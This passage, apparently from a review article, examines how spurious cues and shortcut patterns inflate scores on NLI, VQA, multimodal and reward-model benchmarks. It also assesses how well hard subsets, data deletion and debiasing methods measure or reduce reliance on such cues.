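| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

(Changes come from unrounded scores. For multiple-choice questions, the Qwen2 score is the average probability it gave the correct option, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's accuracy.)

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are generated from templates, and some of the answers are very predictable. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that include one. Qwen2 could learn such patterns from the other questions. MMMU seems to have few such patterns, and GPT-4o's success on it without images probably comes from pretraining, which might have included some of MMMU's questions.

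The untrained score is not enough to distinguish MMStar, whose questions were selected to need the image, from VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Before training, Qwen2 scored about the same on both (24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench). After training, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

The MMMU result depends partly on how Brown and colleagues scored the answers. Qwen2's gain is 5.4 points when measured by accuracy instead of probability. A stronger model might also find patterns that Qwen2 missed.

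Which models a hard subset disadvantages depends on whether the removed questions could be answered from prior knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark. If an evaluator removed every MMMU question that GPT-4o could answer without the image, the remaining questions would reflect the limits of GPT-4o's knowledge, and a model with different knowledge might find them easier. Removing VSI-Bench's predictable questions should mainly lower the scores of models that have learned its patterns, for example by training on questions from the same templates.

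### Testing a pruned version of VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues tested this with VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote filters by hand for each question type and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, such as those about objects close to the average size for their category. They then tested models with and without the videos.

One of the models was LLaVA-Video-7B, tested before and after training on 10,000 questions that the researchers generated from VSI-Bench's templates using different scenes. This training raised its score on the original benchmark by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the videos.

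| | Original: with video | Original: without | Benefit from video | Pruned: with video | Pruned: without | Benefit from video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After training on similar questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |

The pruning increased the benefit from video by 4.3 points for the trained LLaVA-Video and by 6.8 for Cambrian-S, a model designed for spatial reasoning. Removing the same share of questions at random left the benefit at an average of 12.4 points for LLaVA-Video and 19.4 for Cambrian-S, so the increase came from which questions were removed, not from the smaller test. Of the other five models tested, four had much smaller increases and one had a slight decrease.

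On MMMU, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which Qwen2 had improved most with training. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's benefit from images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. We would expect this result if MMMU has few learnable patterns, but it is weak evidence of that because the same model's benefit also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench.

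The untrained LLaVA-Video also lost more than 5 points on the pruned test, both with and without the videos. Some of the patterns in VSI-Bench are facts about the world. The dishwashers in its questions average 90 cm along their longest side and rarely differ from that by more than a few centimetres, so a model that knows how big dishwashers are can answer without having seen other VSI-Bench questions. Removing these questions penalizes models for useful knowledge as well as for learned patterns.

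Pruning also moved InternVL3-9B from fifth to third among the seven models when they were given the videos, putting it ahead of two models from the InternVL2.5 series. This may show that it relies less on the patterns, but the mix of questions also changed. The filters removed 86% of medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present the pruned set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

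The questions that the Stress-Test selects for removal depend on the screening model, even when that model never sees the images. The 1,000 questions ranked highest with LLaMA-3-8B overlapped by only about 60% with those ranked highest with Qwen2-7B. A simpler diagnostic, based on hand-made features such as an object's average size, mostly selected questions that Qwen2-7B did not.

### Choosing an answer without the question

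In multiple-choice tests, the partial input is often the list of options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to make ten, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options. As in NLI, text written by language models seems to contain cues of its own.

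Without this training, Qwen3-4B was right only 23% of the time on MMLU-Pro, so the training taught it to use cues it had not fully used before. A hard subset built from the trained classifier's mistakes would partly test for cues an ordinary user's model has not learned.

The opposite problem occurs when a builder checks for cues only by prompting a model. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. Models prompted with only the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored higher, with 93% accuracy compared with 87%. The correction seems to have removed cues that a prompted model could use while leaving, or even strengthening, those that a trained one could learn.

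A model can choose the right option without seeing the question and without relying on a spurious cue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave only the options to 12 language models, including GPT-5, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models had written on ARC questions. Sometimes a model used a shallow cue. One hidden question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose correctly.

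More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to guess the question, their guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly, compared with 9% if they answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as "soft evidence" because it may not show how a model reached its answer. The reasoning did pass three checks, including one in which the models mentioned cues the researchers had planted.

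In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to divide 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the right option without seeing the question, and the question they inferred differed from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% met this definition.

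If models used these shortcuts when they could see the question, we would expect them to do better on the items that had them. Ten models averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. When each benchmark counted equally, the averages were 73% and 77%, so the items with shortcuts were slightly harder. This is not a clean comparison, because the definition excludes items whose question is easy to infer from the options, and those may be easier in general. It does suggest that a model that can answer without the question need not ignore the question when it is there, a point that Balepur and Rudinger (2024) made in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*

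Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models, and neither did removing the same number of items at random. Three of the ten, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had also served as the screening models, but removing the items with shortcuts lowered their scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The contrast with AFLite is to be expected, because AFLite removed most of the test and left scores near chance, while this screen removed a minority of items and left most of the top scores above 80%.

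### Reward models and the choice of cue

RM-Bench, the benchmark for reward models described earlier, uses cues chosen in advance, rather than a screening model, to determine which comparisons are hard. In the hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A model chooses between two responses, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | Gap |
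|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

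The scores in the top three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who created RM-Bench, and the rest are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The 2024 Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models in the original study, yet it did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons and got only 28.4% of the hard mathematics ones right.

SOLAR's results show why a hard score should not be interpreted alone. SOLAR has the highest hard score among the original study's top 20 models, 13 points ahead of the next best, but it ranks only 14th when both responses have the same style. Its easy score is lower than its hard score, so it seems to score plainer responses higher. This bias helps on hard comparisons because the better response is the plainer one, just as a bias toward elaborate responses helps on easy comparisons.

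By 2025, the best model in the table had nearly closed the gap, but newer models can still have large gaps. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has a gap of 35.5 points. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a 2024 Skywork preference dataset. It scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons and 42.4% on the hard ones. They cite earlier research in which people preferred the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across several public datasets. A cue this weak would fall far below HypoNLI's thresholds, yet reward models trained on such data can develop a strong preference for length.

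Developers who train a model to resist one cue may push it too far in the other direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect solution to each problem with two correct ones. The incorrect solution and the first correct one were of similar length, averaging about 170 to 180 words, and the second was a longer version of the first, averaging 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often at either length. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the longer solutions, but several newer ones penalized them and sometimes preferred a short, incorrect answer. A language model had expanded the long solutions, so some of them may also have been worse.

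Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that penalized length, scores 10.5 points higher on RM-Bench when the correct response is the more elaborate one. It therefore appears to favor longer answers on RM-Bench and shorter ones on the other test. This may be because RM-Bench combines length with formatting and covers chat, code and safety as well as mathematics. An evaluator who used only one of the tests could draw the wrong conclusion about how this model treats long answers.

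The newer models also responded to cues that RM-Bench does not vary. When Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also had the user suggest an incorrect answer to questions that a model could otherwise get right. The models then preferred the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so 31% of the time. That model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which don't measure this effect because none of them includes a user's suggestion.

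## Can the gap be closed without a better model?

The gap can be closed without a better model, because it is the difference between two scores and shrinks when a model gets worse on the easy subset. In the 2020 paper HypoNLI, Liu and colleagues tried two ways of making models rely less on cues. They deleted training instances that contained cues, and they trained a model to resist cues without deleting anything. Both methods narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering the score on the easy subset.

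### Deleting training instances that contain cues

At each threshold λ, Liu and colleagues retrained InferSent on the SNLI training data left after the deletions described earlier. As a control, they trained it on random samples of the same size with the same mix of labels.

| InferSent trained on | Easy | Hard | Unassigned | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SNLI training data | 97.2% | 58.9% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 38.3 |
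| Data without cues above 0.8 | 90.4% | 60.0% | 82.2% | 82.9% | 30.4 |
| Random sample of that size (67%) | 96.9% | 56.6% | 81.6% | 83.5% | 40.3 |
| Data without cues above 0.5 | 64.6% | 56.0% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 8.6 |
| Random sample of that size (4%) | 93.8% | 48.7% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 45.1 |

(The unassigned scores, for the 7,737 test instances in neither subset, follow from the other figures.)

Deleting cues above 0.5 almost closed the gap, but it lowered the model's score by 32.6 points on the easy subset and 2.9 points on the hard subset.

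Training on random samples of the same size widened the gap from 38.3 to 45.1 points, so the narrowing must have come from which instances were missing. Compared with these samples, deleting the cues raised the hard score by 7.3 points, a benefit that a comparison with the full training set would hide. It also lowered the easy score by 29.2 points and the overall score by 9.5. InferSent picks up cues quickly, since about 22,000 random training pairs were enough for it to score 93.8% on the easy subset.

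The earlier fallback model helps to separate these effects. In it, k is the probability that a system works out the answer, and c is the probability that it follows the cue when it can't. For the smallest training sets, deleting the cues instead of random instances lowers c from 83% to 14%, but it also lowers k from 46% to 38%. At λ = 0.8, c falls from 90% to 68% and k stays at 55%. The milder deletion therefore seems to have reduced InferSent's reliance on cues without making it worse at the task, but most of the gap remained.

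Liu and colleagues emphasize that models trained on the two thirds of the data left after deletion at λ = 0.8 did better on the hard subset than models trained on all the data. Accuracy on that subset was higher by 1.1 points for InferSent, 0.5 for DAM and 2.7 for ESIM, or about four, two and nine more correct answers, but overall accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

### Training a model to resist cues

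InferSent converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the lists for both sentences to choose a label. Liu and colleagues added a second classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis's list alone. They trained this second classifier to predict correctly and InferSent to make it fail, while still training the main classifier to choose the correct label.

They then added "guidance", which gives instances with cues more weight in training the opponent and instances without cues more weight in training the main classifier. They also added "reweighting", which adjusts these weights during training, raising them whenever the easy-hard gap on the development set is at least 15 points.

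| | Easy | Hard | Unassigned | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InferSent | 97.2% | 58.9% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 38.3 |
| With an opponent | 92.5% | 59.9% | 80.0% | 81.6% | 32.6 |
| With guidance | 86.9% | 63.3% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 23.6 |
| With guidance and reweighting | 78.2% | 67.3% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 10.9 |

The last version gained 8.4 points on the hard subset and lost 19 on the easy one. Because the easy subset is much larger, that means about 27 more correct answers on hard instances and 334 fewer on easy ones. In the fallback model, k stays between 56% and 58% in all four versions, while c drops from 90% to 25%. By this estimate, InferSent became much less likely to follow a cue when it couldn't work out the answer, but no better at working it out.

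The gap of 10.9 points is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used the gap as a target when reweighting. They measured it on development data, so they did not tune on the test instances, but both sets had the same kind of cues. On MultiNLI, the same procedure narrowed the gap from 38.3 to 20.6 points and lowered overall accuracy from 70.4% to 66.5%.

### How deletion can create the opposite cue

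Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that deleting easy instances might not remove cues. Suppose 1,000 training hypotheses contain "no", and 750 of them are contradictions. Deleting those 750 leaves only entailment and neutral hypotheses with "no", so a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues also pointed out that models can learn real inferences from easy instances, for example that a dog is an animal. They suggested balancing cues across the labels instead of eliminating them.

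Liu and colleagues replied that their patterns mostly consist of several words. In MultiNLI, they would delete hypotheses containing "There are no" or "no # on" (# stands for any word), but not every hypothesis containing "no". They also deleted matching instances regardless of their label, which avoids the most direct way of reversing a cue.

However, deletion can still reverse a single word's association with a label. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no" and 750 of them are contradictions. If 800 of the 1,000 match a longer pattern, including 740 contradictions, deleting them leaves 200 hypotheses, of which only 10 are contradictions. If 700 match instead, including 650 contradictions, a third of the remaining 300 are contradictions and the word is balanced. The outcome depends on the data, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often single words went with each label after deletion.

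The reply also fits SNLI less well. There, "no" by itself indicates contradiction with 82.7% probability, so deletion at λ = 0.8 removes every hypothesis that contains it in lower case. This can't reverse the cue, but it leaves the model no training examples with the word. "Animal" indicates entailment with 68.5% probability, so it disappears at λ = 0.6 or lower. Losing such examples may be one reason k fell so much at λ = 0.5.

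Reversal still occurs in newer systems. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the recent reward models that penalized long correct answers had been trained on data that developers had selected to remove a preference for length.

### Scoring well by avoiding the usual answer

Ranking models by hard accuracy alone would not solve the problem, because a model can raise its hard score by avoiding whatever label the cue suggests. Suppose InferSent kept its k of 58% but, on the remaining instances, chose at random between the two labels the cue did not indicate. It would score about 79% on HypoNLI's hard subset, which beats RoBERTa's 75.8%, but only 58% on the easy subset. In a task with only two labels, avoiding the cued one always gives the right answer on a hard instance.

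This happened with VQA-CP, a rearranged version of VQA v2. Its builders grouped the questions by their first few words and moved them between the training and test sets so that the usual answers differed. For example, a type of question usually answered "yes" in training is usually answered "no" in the test set. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that the training and test answer distributions were roughly the inverse of each other, and that many published methods exploited this, deliberately or not.

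To show how much this could matter, they built methods with no practical use. One counted how often each answer occurred for each type of question in training, then drew answers at random, with rarer answers more likely to be drawn. It used neither the image nor the rest of the question. Another used the ordinary UpDown model but always gave its second choice. They also trained UpDown with a penalty for giving the correct answer when a question was paired with a random image.

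| | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Test: overall | Held-out training data: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| UpDown, first choice prohibited | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| UpDown with random-image penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

On both yes/no and number questions, the inverted random answers beat all nine published methods that Teney and colleagues list. None of those methods scored above 72.8% on yes/no questions or 31.1% on number questions. Preventing UpDown from giving its first-choice answer raised its overall test score by 1.8 points but more than halved its accuracy on data like its training set.

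Researchers often missed such losses because they retrained their models on VQA v2 before checking ordinary accuracy. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so avoiding the usual answer lowers accuracy less there. The random-image penalty lowered UpDown's accuracy by 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP training data, but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

Tuning on the test set made the problem worse. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and many researchers chose their settings by the test score. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) acknowledged in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* that they did this for one of their methods, following earlier work, and called it an important caveat. The random-image results in the table come from the setting with the best overall test score. That setting hardly beats UpDown on "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess. A weaker penalty raised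 the score on those questions to 46.0% and lowered the score on similar held-out questions by 2.3 points. Teney and colleagues think such a setting may improve generalization, but nobody choosing by overall score would have picked it.

### The same methods on VQA-CE

Dancette and colleagues tested seven bias-reduction methods on VQA-CE, the split of VQA v2 based on mined rules. They trained UpDown with each method on the ordinary VQA v2 training set, so the test answers no longer inverted the training distribution.

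| | Easy | Counterexamples | Overall | Gap | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 76.7% | 33.9% | 63.5% | 42.8 | 39.7% |
| RUBi | 75.0% | 32.3% | 61.9% | 42.8 | 44.2% |
| ESR | 76.2% | 33.3% | 63.0% | 42.9 | 48.5% |
| LMH + RMFE | 73.3% | 33.1% | 61.0% | 40.2 | 54.6% |
| LMH | 73.1% | 34.3% | 61.2% | 38.9 | 52.1% |
| LMH + CSS | 62.1% | 34.4% | 53.6% | 27.7 | 59.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.6% | 34.3% | 63.6% | 42.3 | 39.5% |
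| Random-image penalty | 76.2% | 34.4% | 63.3% | 41.8 | 55.4% |

Six of the seven methods lowered overall accuracy. Three of those six also lowered accuracy on the counterexamples, and none of the seven raised counterexample accuracy by more than 0.5 points. LMH + CSS had the best VQA-CP score and the smallest gap on VQA-CE, but by far the lowest overall accuracy. Its gap was 15.1 points smaller than UpDown's because it lost 14.6 points on the easy subset and gained less than half a point on the counterexamples.

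The random-image penalty raised UpDown's score by more than 15 points on VQA-CP but by only 0.5 on VQA-CE's counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that many of the methods depend on the inverted answers in VQA-CP. VQA-CP also concerns only cues in the opening words of the question, while most of VQA-CE's rules combine words with objects in the image.

### Resisting one cue and following another

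A method can work on the cue it targets but make a model worse on another. In their later study of debiasing strategies, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI to rely less on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They first trained a weak model on overlap features alone. While training BERT, they multiplied its probabilities by the weak model's, so learning what the overlap already predicted did little to reduce the training loss. They then tested BERT without the weak model.

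BERT's accuracy on HANS, which tests word overlap, rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. On HypoNLI's hard subset for MultiNLI's new genres, it fell from 73.9% to 70.1%. The drop is about 14 answers and could be partly chance. But a second method aimed at word overlap also lowered the score, to 70.6%, and both methods lowered BERT's accuracy by about a point on the much larger SNLI-hard. Using the second method against sentence-length cues instead raised BERT's score to 75.2% on HypoNLI's hard subset and lowered it to 56.9% on HANS.

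Combining three models, each trained to resist a different kind of cue, avoided the trade-off and scored 72.5% on HANS and 73.9% on HypoNLI's hard subset. However, Liu and colleagues compared the combination with a single ordinary BERT, and combining several models often improves accuracy by itself.

The average HANS score can also hide a trade-off within HANS. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT with a similar method and reported accuracy separately for each half of HANS. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 62.2% on pairs that are not entailed, where word overlap misleads, but fell from 98.5% to 71.6% on entailed pairs. The gap shrank from 69.2 to 9.4 points, but the average HANS score rose by only 3 points, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 80.0%.

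Rajaee and colleagues also examined SNLI pairs with little overlap, where the cue suggests non-entailment. When the premise contained some, but less than a fifth, of the hypothesis's words, ordinary BERT scored 96.7% on pairs that were not entailed and 55.5% on entailed ones. The three debiasing methods they tried did little to change this gap, though entailed pairs with few words in common may simply be harder.

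When an image contains two spurious cues, removing one can lower accuracy. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested cue removal on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object suggest the type of car. A simple classifier using features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, was 38.7% accurate on its worst combination of car, background and object. After a method called PRISM removed the cues suggested by a language model, worst-combination accuracy fell to 3.2% and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 61.5%. When PRISM was given the real cues, worst-combination accuracy was still only 17.7%. Mertia and colleagues think the two cues overlap in CLIP's features, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use.

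### When a smaller gap comes with real improvement

Not every method has these drawbacks. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports a method that gained 7 points on an NLI test designed to defeat cues and slightly improved accuracy on the ordinary test. The method that Rajaee and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on MultiNLI but raised it from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a separate dataset with fewer known cues.

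Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* why a lower easy score need not mean that a model has become worse. They split a test set for reward models into an easy part, where people preferred the longer response, and a hard part, where they did not. Losing some accuracy on the easy part may only mean that the model has stopped using length. For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, their method lowered the easy score from 80.9% to 69.1% and raised the hard score from 47.6% to 66.4%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 66.4% to 67.3%.

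These scores alone can't show whether the new model judges quality better, so Zhao and colleagues also used it to pick the best of eight responses from a language model. GPT-4 then compared the chosen responses with fixed reference answers, with a correction for its preference for longer answers. The share of wins rose from 62.9% to 66.7%, although the chosen responses were shorter on average. This is better evidence of improvement than the smaller gap, because it comes from a different task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer, so the ideal gap may not be zero.

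Fein and colleagues narrowed the length gap without retraining. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of long and short correct answers, then removed that component from every representation. This reduced the preference for long answers in an older model and the penalty on them in newer ones, without lowering accuracy on short answers.

### Which scores to report

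Evaluators should report easy, hard, unassigned and overall accuracy together, all measured on the same trained copy of the model. Comparing models by the gap alone would favour InferSent trained without cues above 0.5, and comparing them by hard accuracy alone would favour a model that avoids the usual answer.

The score on unassigned instances helps explain a fall on the easy subset. InferSent trained with guidance and reweighting lost 19 points on the easy subset but only 0.6 on unassigned instances, which suggests it had mostly lost the help of strong cues. After deletion at λ = 0.5, InferSent also lost 14.8 points on unassigned instances. Some of that loss may come from weaker cues, but the comparison with a random sample of the same size suggests the model also became worse at the task.

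Researchers should not use the hard subset to choose the model or its settings. Choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky ones, even without deliberate gaming. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were unrelated, the best score on 327 instances would be about 65% on average. The inflation would be smaller for models that make similar mistakes.

A separate validation set with its own hard instances avoids this, but it may contain too few of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods for image classifiers and found that having too few cue-conflicting validation images made the choice of model and settings unreliable. Evaluators also need to report how they selected models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*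 (2025) selected the version of each method with the highest accuracy on the worst group, even for methods that need no group labels for training. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how they would perform without group labels. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) varied the mix of groups in the validation data and found that accuracy on the rarest group often changed considerably.

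Ordinary validation accuracy is not a neutral substitute, because it rewards cue-following when the cues are usually right. By that measure, the unmodified InferSent would have beaten every debiased version. One solution is to choose settings with one set of cues and report results on others. Mikula and colleagues did this for question answering, tuning two debiasing methods on one cue and testing them on that cue and others. Both methods worked best on the cue used for tuning, often by a large margin, so testing on that cue alone would have exaggerated how well they worked.
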